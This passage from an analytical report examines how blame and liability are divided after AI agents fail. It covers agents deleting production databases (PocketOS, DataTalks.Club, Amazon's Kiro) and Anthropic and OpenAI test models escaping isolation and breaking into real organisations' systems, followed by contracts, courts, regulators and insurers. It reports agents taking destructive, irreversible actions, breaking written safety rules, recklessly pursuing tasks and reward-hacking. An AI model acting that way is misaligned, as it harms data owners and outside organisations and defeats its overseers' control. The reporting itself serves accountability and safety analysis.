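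PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. He accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that failed and called Railway's failures "arguably worse". Railway had let a single command delete a volume without confirmation, stored backups in the same volume as the data, and allowed a token issued for managing web domains to delete everything. Crane had contacted lawyers, and he left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

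Crane's post had received more than 6.8 million views by 30 April, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X thought user error could be just as much to blame. Under Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, one reader called the deletion "a failing of PocketOS first" and another wrote that customers are responsible for their own data and backups. Some people evidently blame the user even when the user has published a long, detailed case against the suppliers.

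Railway's explanation changed over the following days. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In a later statement to ABC News, he said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had made the deletion through an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay. He blamed the agent and the customer first, but also admitted a gap in Railway's own product.

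Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, was more candid about the token. He wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose and the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Crane had claimed that customers couldn't limit tokens at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to one workspace or one project, but doesn't describe any as restricted to particular operations. Crane may therefore have been wrong that customers couldn't limit a token to part of an account, but right that they couldn't limit which operations it allowed.

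The companies that supplied the agent said much less. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Anthropic had not yet replied to Live Science when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware's follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, noted that neither company appeared to have addressed its part in the deletion. ABC's report mistakenly described Cursor as Railway's product, so some of its audience may have blamed Railway for the agent as well.

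Railway recovered the data over the weekend from its disaster backups. By Tuesday 28 April, four days after the deletion, it had changed its API so that customers could undo any deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how it presents tokens. Railway made these product changes even though it had made neither the agent nor the model.

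Crane had also asked for, among other things, published recovery times and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Railway's undo period gives some of the same protection as a confirmation step. It may be more reliable, because it still helps after a person or an agent has approved the wrong action. Abdelwahab's post included no commitment on how quickly Railway would recover lost data in future.

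### Claude Code and a developer who blamed himself

Two months earlier, an agent had destroyed the online course platform of DataTalks.Club. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, who teaches data engineering, described the loss in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in a post titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what already exists. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates.

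Grigorev stopped the run and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file across, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. This added the live course platform to Terraform's list. When the agent suggested letting Terraform delete everything on that list, Grigorev didn't object. The deletion removed the platform, two and a half years of students' work, and every backup he could see.

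"This incident was my fault," he wrote. He told an interviewer the same in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, explaining that he had turned off the agent's permission checks and ignored its advice to keep the two websites separate. But he also said he had told the agent not to touch the live system and to show him a list before deleting anything. He hadn't noticed it replace the file. Another customer could have written a post as angry as Crane's about the same facts.

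Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when Fortune covered the case. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, pointed out that Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their permission, and that some programmers give it more freedom because this saves time.

Grigorev began his repairs within hours. During the 24 hours AWS staff took to restore a copy that customers can't see, he turned on deletion protection, set up backups that Terraform doesn't control and moved the crucial file to shared storage. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. All of these changes were to his own procedures. He considered using a separate AWS account for live systems, but later told Rootly that this would be too much work for one person.

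He did complain that deleting a database on AWS also deletes its backups, which he hadn't known, and said he didn't know who had thought that was a good idea. Neither his postmortem nor the interview mentions any change by Anthropic or AWS in response.

### Amazon's Kiro and "user error"

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses. In mid-December 2025, an AWS system was down for 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

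A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent act without human intervention. That was a criticism of how the company worked, but Amazon blamed the employee who used the tool. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company attributed the outage to "user error, not AI error" and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this employee had broader permissions than expected.

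Amazon then published a rebuttal, saying that the interruption had affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with no tool at all. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

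Amazon's argument about permissions is sound but incomplete. A narrower role would probably have stopped the deletion, and an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but the role doesn't explain why Kiro did. According to Engadget, Amazon also wanted 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked how quickly staff adopted it. Because Amazon was the vendor, deployer and employer, blaming the user kept the fault inside the company but moved it away from a product Amazon was selling.

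Amazon's remedy matched this explanation. The company said it had added numerous safeguards but named only one, a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. It did not say when it made the change, but its statement came about two months after the outage. Amazon mentioned no change to Kiro, so customers who bought Kiro would gain nothing from the one safeguard it named.

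In March 2026, after a different series of outages had affected Amazon's website and app, CNBC and the Financial Times viewed a version of an internal document that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Nolan. CNBC reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the staff meeting to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that a user error had caused that incident and the company's systems had failed to contain the impact.

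Nolan's article doesn't explain the deletion. Someone may have been correcting a claim the evidence didn't support, or protecting the reputation of the company's AI tools. Either way, engineers who read only the final version had less reason to ask whether the tools needed changing.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were taking hacking tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

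No customer had given these models a task, but another company could still share the blame. Anthropic reported that the incidents had involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside partner, and described them as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. At that point, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the exercise.

In a September report, Anthropic reversed its earlier view and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. When the researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude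 said.

Anthropic adopted many of the remedies before this final diagnosis. It already suspected both poor security and flaws in the models when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after the first disclosure. By then it had paused some tests and the riskier parts of its training, and had built a monitor that stops a model from trying to leave a test environment. It had also asked outside testers to check the isolation of their test environments before each test and to give models explicit limits. By September it had added tests for the behaviours in the incidents and was expanding the training meant to prevent them. METR, an independent evaluator, had agreed to investigate.

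These remedies covered both the company's procedures and the product. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, sealing the test environment would have seemed almost enough. Under its later explanation, the model also had to behave better. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no single root cause and only tentatively credited the improvement to changes in training.

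Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident, and it might not have found its own incidents otherwise. The first search missed a fourth incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models were also being tested for hacking ability. In July 2026 they escaped an isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

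Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent on their part", according to TechCentral.ie, but Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way.

OpenAI first said that its models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and had exploited a flaw in another company's software. It accepted much more of the fault five weeks later in its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Training had reinforced some kinds of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had run these internal tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem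 in July didn't know what the signs meant. The company estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI immediately tightened controls on its infrastructure, even though this would slow research, and restricted access to the model mainly responsible. By 26 August it had paused part of the training of models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It had also required monitoring for more of its training and testing. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI was also developing training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

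Most of these changes were to OpenAI's own procedures, while the new training was meant to change the models it sells. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

### Whether the remedy followed the diagnosis

In most of these cases, the people and companies involved tried to fix what they blamed. Masad blamed Replit's product and changed it, Grigorev blamed himself and changed his habits, and Amazon blamed an employee's permissions and tightened access. OpenAI and Anthropic found faults in both their procedures and their models, and worked on both.

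This pattern is weaker evidence for the power of blame than it seems, because people can usually change only what they control. Grigorev could reorganise his backups but couldn't redesign Claude Code, even if he blamed it. A company may also choose an explanation that suits the remedy it prefers. If Amazon had decided that Kiro was too prone to deleting things, it would have had to consider changing a product already on sale, which is harder than asking engineers to check each other's access. It's unclear from Amazon's public statement whether the company settled on the explanation or the remedy first.

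PocketOS and DataTalks.Club make the most useful comparison. In both cases, an agent deleted a live database, the customer's backups disappeared with it, and the hosting company turned out to have a copy that the customer couldn't see. Crane, of PocketOS, blamed the host, which changed its product within four days. Grigorev, of DataTalks.Club, blamed himself and built his own extra backups, and his accounts mention no change by the host. This difference is what we would expect if blaming users weakens companies' incentive to make their products safer.

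The two hosts also differed in other ways. AWS already offered deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on only afterwards, so it could reasonably consider the problem solved for customers who used it. Railway let users undo deletions for a period on its website but not through the interface that agents use, which is harder to defend. Railway was also accused by name in front of millions of readers, presumably including some of its customers.

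### Product fixes while people blamed the user

Railway's case contradicts the strongest version of the worry, that a company will leave its product unchanged if it can blame the customer. Cooper blamed a customer's AI and the token it held, but Railway still closed the gap. Replit's changes also reached customers whether or not those customers thought Lemkin had been foolish.

Both fixes may have been easy decisions. Railway already had the undo feature and only needed to extend it. Under the earlier arithmetic for all-or-nothing safeguards, a company that bears 6% of $1 million in expected losses would spend $50,000 to prevent them, but not $600,000. Blaming users could therefore stop an expensive redesign without stopping a cheap fix. Cases in which companies quickly made cheap changes are weak evidence on whether blaming users discourages expensive ones.

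The most expensive known changes, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses, came after failures with no user to blame. Anthropic also published long reports on its own tests but apparently made no public statement in the weeks after Claude-powered agents deleted two customers' databases. But breaking into other organisations' systems is far more alarming than losing data that a host can restore, and both companies feared what more capable models might do next. Either company might have spent as much after an equally serious failure while a customer was using its model.

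A vendor's silence after a failure doesn't prove that it changed nothing. By September 2026, Claude Code had an automatic mode with classifiers that block dangerous actions, which might help users who, like Grigorev, don't want to approve every step. Anthropic mentioned the classifiers while discussing its own tests, so there is no evidence that Grigorev's loss prompted them. Cursor could also have improved its agent without announcing it. If it really changed nothing after Crane blamed it by name, then public blame isn't always enough to make a vendor improve its agent.

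### Why a few famous cases cannot settle it

The customer publicly blamed a supplier in two of the four failures during ordinary work, Replit and PocketOS. Those were also the only two in which a company announced a relevant product change. Four cases are too few to rule out coincidence. If blame and product changes were unrelated, two changes distributed at random among the four cases would still fall on that pair one time in six.

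The four cases are also not a random sample. Crane's post spread widely, and Lemkin already had an audience. Users who blame themselves, as Grigorev did, are probably underrepresented here and in the incident databases. Vendors may also fix many faults after private complaints that reporters never hear about. Public cases therefore tend to combine blame for the vendor with heavy publicity, which makes it hard to tell which of the two led the company to act. If companies acted mainly because of the publicity, a famous failure that everyone blamed on the user might also lead to a fix.

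The companies might also have made some of these changes without being blamed. Cooper told ABC News that the further improvements he was discussing with Crane had all been in development before the deletion. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 to repair flaws in them, well before it discovered that its models had attacked anyone. When a fix comes a few days after public blame, engineers may have nearly finished it already, although the blame could still have affected when they released it.

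The public's judgment is the least certain part of each story. The accounts quote founders, executives, employees and a few angry readers, who don't represent the public. Nobody seems to have surveyed customers about whether PocketOS or Railway was more at fault, or checked how many left Railway afterwards. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, so even a furious customer may put little commercial pressure on the companies that make agents.

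The table compares the six cases and gives the time from each failure to the first reported changes. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the time starts at the company's first public disclosure instead.

| Case | Who blamed whom | The company's account | Main changes and timing | Where the changes were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Customer blamed Replit and, slightly, himself | The deletion should never have been possible | Separate live database; rollout began within days | Product |
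| PocketOS, April 2026 | Customer blamed Railway and Cursor; many readers blamed the customer | Railway cited a customer's "rogue" AI, a broad token and its own old code; no known statement from Cursor or Anthropic | 48-hour undo and delayed deletion of backups; four days | The host's product; no announced change to the agent or model |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Customer blamed himself | No reply from Anthropic by the time of Fortune's report | Independent backups and limits on agents; about one day | User's procedures |
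| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon blamed its employee; a senior colleague called the outage foreseeable | "User error" in access controls | Peer review for access to live systems; within about two months | Deployer's procedures |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic first blamed the test setup, then also its models | Operational failure, later revised to misaligned behaviour | Monitoring, rules for testers and new model tests; most within a month | Company procedures and model training |
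| OpenAI's tests, July 2026 | OpenAI blamed its own training, safeguards and response | The incident should never have occurred | Tighter controls at once; training pause and compulsory monitoring within five weeks | Company procedures and model training |

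## Contracts, courts and regulators: when blame becomes a cost

PocketOS's founder contacted lawyers after an agent deleted the company's database. A customer who does this may find that the vendor's terms of service, which the customer accepted before anything went wrong, largely determine who pays.

### What vendors settle in advance

Treude found that the terms of nine AI coding tools leave responsibility with the user. The general consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models run most agents, take the same approach. In late 2025, all three companies offered their services to American customers "as is", with no warranty that the services would work properly. OpenAI made customers responsible for what they put into its products and what came out, and told them to check the output before relying on it. Anthropic's terms covered agents more directly, making customers responsible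 for the actions Claude took on their instructions.

Each company also capped its liability. OpenAI's cap was the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's was $100 or six months' payments, and Google's was $200 or twelve months' fees. Standard business contracts often set the cap at a year's fees, though a large customer may be able to negotiate a higher one.

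Suppose the veterinary clinics pay $200 a month for their agent and lose $100,000 when it deletes their records. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the vendor owes at most $2,400, or 2.4% of the harm. In the earlier example where only the vendor can prevent failures, a vendor that bore that share of the harm would spend about $0.55 million on safety instead of $9 million.

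With such a limit, how harshly people judge the bookkeeper makes no difference to the clinics' claim. A jury would award $20,000 if it put 20% of the fault on the vendor and $80,000 if it put 80%, but the contract reduces either award to $2,400. Public blame can then affect the vendor only in other ways, such as lost customers or lawsuits by people who never signed the contract.

A limit on damages also weakens the incentive to make failures less severe. If the vendor kept deleted records for thirty days, the clinics might lose $5,000 of work instead of $100,000. A vendor entirely at fault would owe $2,400 either way, so the contract gives it a reason to prevent deletions but not to make them reversible.

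The law overrides some of these terms. California doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to limits on damages for deliberate injury. An agent's mistaken deletion is neither fraud nor deliberate harm by the vendor, so the clinics' limit would probably still apply.

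British consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The Act also gives consumers a remedy when paid-for digital content damages their devices or files in a way that reasonable care would have prevented. A business can exclude this remedy only if the term doing so is fair. Someone whose agent wiped the family photos might be able to use this rule if a court treated the agent as digital content. The rule would not cover the clinics, because they are a business.

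A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The pet owners never accepted the vendor's terms, so they could sue without any limit on damages, although they might struggle to show that the vendor owed them a duty or that a lost vaccination record had cost them much. Even if they won, the vendor might recover its costs from the clinics. For example, OpenAI's terms require business customers to cover the company's losses if an outsider sues over their use of the product.

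### Two companies that told customers to check

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered who should pay for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

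Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

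Rivers rejected Air Canada's attempts to blame the chatbot and the customer. But Air Canada was the deployer, and he did not decide whether any company that had supplied the chatbot was liable. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was too small to affect an airline's budget. The cost would matter more if thousands of customers brought similar claims.

A German court reached a similar conclusion about a much larger company in June 2026. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), it ruled that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. The court rejected the defences that users can check the information themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, and it treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Google both develops and sells the system, so the ruling puts the cost on a vendor.

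Both products only supplied information, so neither was an agent. In both cases the user could have prevented the harm by checking the information, and the company had some basis for saying so. A vendor that relies on confirmation prompts has a stronger version of this argument, because it can show that the user saw a specific warning and approved a specific step.

### How a court would judge the product

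American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. One is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. Under the second test, the clinics' lawyers could argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation only before deletions, or kept deleted records for a month.

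Companies also have to consider foreseeable misuse. If a manufacturer can predict that ordinary people will misuse its product, it may have to design for that misuse, even if the manual forbids it. A vendor whose records show that most customers turn off a prompt within a week can't easily claim that it didn't foresee the bookkeeper's decision.

Under comparative fault, the jury then assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the victim's share reduces the damages. In many American states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. On a $100,000 loss, the vendor could owe $51,000 if the clinics were 49% at fault, but nothing if they were 51% at fault. A slight public tendency to blame users could therefore have a large effect in a close case. The 2.6-point gap that Awad and Levine found in their representative sample would be enough to push the victim's share above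 half in some cases.

The clinics might never reach a jury. American courts often don't let a business sue over a purely financial loss from a product it bought unless the contract allows it, and they haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The limit on suing over financial losses doesn't block claims for deaths and injuries, but most agent failures so far have destroyed only data.

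### A driver and a car company

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) did reach a jury. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

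McGee, who had settled with the victims before the trial, accepted that he had been careless. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

| | Amount |
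|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of that compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | About $243 million |

Tesla's share was lower than the 43% to 49% that Awad and Levine's ratings would predict. One trial can't show how juries usually divide fault, but this one fits the worry that people put most of the blame on the driver.

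The punitive damages made that division matter much less. Tesla bore a third of the fault, but the verdict required it to pay 188% of what the jury thought would compensate the victims. If victims sued and won after only about half of such crashes, a company that paid that much each time would, on average, pay for roughly all of the harm. Punitive damages can therefore restore a safety incentive that the driver's share of blame has weakened. Juries award them only for conduct much worse than carelessness, so a vendor with an ordinary design fault may never face them.

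Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, presumably because it expected to do better at trial. It had some reason to expect that, since a Los Angeles jury had cleared it in 2023 after a driver sued over another Autopilot crash. Jurors in that case told Reuters that Tesla had warned drivers clearly and that distraction was to blame.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it would appeal, so the final cost could be lower. Seven years is also a long time for a company to wait after a crash to learn what a design decision costs. A vendor that replaces its agent every few months could have retired the product long before a verdict.

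### Lawsuits over what agents do

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for a user. Perplexity argued that the agent had the user's permission to log in. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that it probably needed Amazon's permission too, and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Under the judge's reasoning, a vendor could not rely on the user's consent alone when its agent enters someone else's system.

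Perplexity intended its agent to log in to those accounts. Companies are harder to prosecute when their agents break into systems unexpectedly, because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its models to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on current law for such cases.

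The law professor Paul Ohm said at a Senate hearing that if readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks it is getting harder for companies to plead ignorance. The first company whose agent hacked an outsider could claim it did not know this was possible, but no company can claim that after a third or fourth case. This argument is stronger for negligence than for crime. A company that knows an agent might someday attack a stranger is careless if it tests the agent without proper isolation, but that does not mean it knew about a particular attack.

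Because of this gap, nobody has to pay for some harms. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning applies most clearly to criminal law. Victims can still sue for negligence if they can show what the company should have done differently.

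### Laws that limit excuses

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, an excuse that "rogue AI" headlines can suggest to readers. A vendor can't use this defense in court, and neither can the clinics if the pet owners sue them.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable, however. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. A vendor that can no longer blame its agent may therefore try harder to blame the bookkeeper. This could work, since mock jurors in a study by Nguyen and colleagues sometimes moved an AI's share of fault to the user or the victim when they had to divide it again.

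The EU has gone further, though its law covers fewer victims. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects whether or not they were careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn after release. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes victims under the directive.

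The directive is unusually clear about shared fault. Suppose a repair shop uses an agent to clean up a family's computer, and a defect causes the agent to wipe their photos. The shop's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the family. If the family had run the agent themselves and been careless, a court could reduce or refuse damages. Blaming the user can protect the manufacturer only when the user is also the victim, as is usual when people delete their own data.

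Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. This could help break the cycle in which nobody investigates the product because everyone already blames the user. A victim who thinks a design fault contributed would not have to prove it with only the logs the vendor chose to share.

None of this would help the clinics, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers lost data only if nobody uses that data for professional purposes. The same limits exclude PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and most other businesses whose databases agents have deleted.

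### Proposals in Congress

American officials have increasingly favoured liability as a way to make AI safer. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this policy to cause disputes over who pays, since it's unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is at fault.

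Two proposals in Congress differ on that question. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. This standard resembles a negligence rule, so a developer could avoid liability by taking reasonable care. The bill also covers companies that operate agents, and it includes criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

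Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue. It would therefore help companies like Hugging Face more than customers who had agreed to a vendor's terms.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued at a hearing that civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Liability could also give users a reason to restrict what their agents can access. But prosecutors may go after users first if the penalties for them are easier to enforce.

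Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the objections that rules making developers pay regardless of fault might not work, could discourage companies from releasing open-source models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect makes economic sense because a model developer that has to pay for a deployer's careless permissions may prefer to sell the finished service itself and control the permissions. That could make agents safer, but it would leave customers with fewer companies to choose from.

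### The FTC and the man with the hammer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for Congress or for a victim to sue. In April 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers that the agency should use its existing powers and not become a general regulator of AI (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). His predecessor Lina Khan, a Democrat who wanted much stricter enforcement, has also called for using existing laws against dangerous AI products (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026).

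On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Austin, an interviewer asked FTC chairman Ferguson what the agency could do about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Ferguson replied that as long as he was chairman he would resist "anthropomorphizing" these tools, and he rejected the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He said companies had announced that agents broke loose, but the audit trails showed that the agents had followed instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as concluding that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

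Ferguson's account of the facts is too simple. OpenAI and Anthropic told their models to hack, but only within tests, and not to attack the real organisations that the models broke into. PocketOS's agent broke written safety rules. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent still used only the access people had given it, so its power came from them. This is a better argument for Ferguson's conclusion because it holds whether or not the agent obeyed.

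In ordinary agent failures, the hammer comparison could also make the user look worse. A vendor testing its own agent is the one holding the hammer, but when the clinics' agent deletes their records, the person holding it is most obviously the bookkeeper. Refusing to blame the AI therefore doesn't necessarily direct blame to the vendor.

Ferguson's record suggests he would limit vendors' responsibility. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a company selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would break the law. The same day, he supported a case against another company, DoNotPay, for misleading customers about what its AI could do. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

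This difference matters because the FTC can act against practices that are either unfair or deceptive. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A vendor could answer that the bookkeeper could easily have avoided the deletion by leaving the prompt on, so the legal test gives it a reason to blame the user. Under the deception test, a company that advertises a safeguard that doesn't work, as Crane accused Cursor of doing, can't excuse the advertisement by pointing to the customer's carelessness.

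On 30 September, five days after Ferguson spoke, a senior FTC official disclosed an industry-wide inquiry. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes it as the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which had investigated some of the incidents for both companies. The official said Ferguson already had concerns about the companies, but the attack on Hugging Face made those concerns more urgent.

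According to the Milwaukee Sun, Anthropic had also warned investors in its IPO prospectus that agents create large legal risks that are hard to predict. Companies preparing to sell shares have a reason to list every possible risk, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expected large costs.

The FTC has found no violation so far, and it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it normally issues an order that the company must follow for years, with fines if it doesn't. For a large vendor, complying with such an order and delaying products while lawyers check them may cost more than a fine.

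Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails could also change what vendors record. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that companies will need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Such logs would help investigators, but they could favour whoever designed them. A log that records the bookkeeper's approval but not the wording of the prompt would make the vendor look better than it should. Brinsa suggests separating the developer's instructions and defaults, the access the deployer granted and the user's request, which would reduce that risk.

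### Insurers

Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a present cost, because insurers charge for that risk every year. *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, including claims involving agents, from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

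An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not with a single AI mistake that led to thousands of losses at once. Agents pose this risk because so many run on the same few models. If an update made one model slightly more likely to delete files, customers across industries could make claims in the same week.

If the clinics' insurer excluded agents from coverage, the clinics would bear the loss themselves. The exclusion would not directly cost the vendor anything, because its contract would still limit its payment to $2,400. But the clinics might then choose not to use an agent, or demand one that could not permanently delete anything. A deployer without insurance has more reason to compare products on safety, provided it can find out which are safer.

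Insurers that do offer cover could supply some of that information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. An insurer with many customers can learn which products lead to claims, even if each customer blames itself. It has less interest than the public does in whether the bookkeeper was foolish, because it can charge more to insure a product that people often misuse.

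### Whether the law follows public blame

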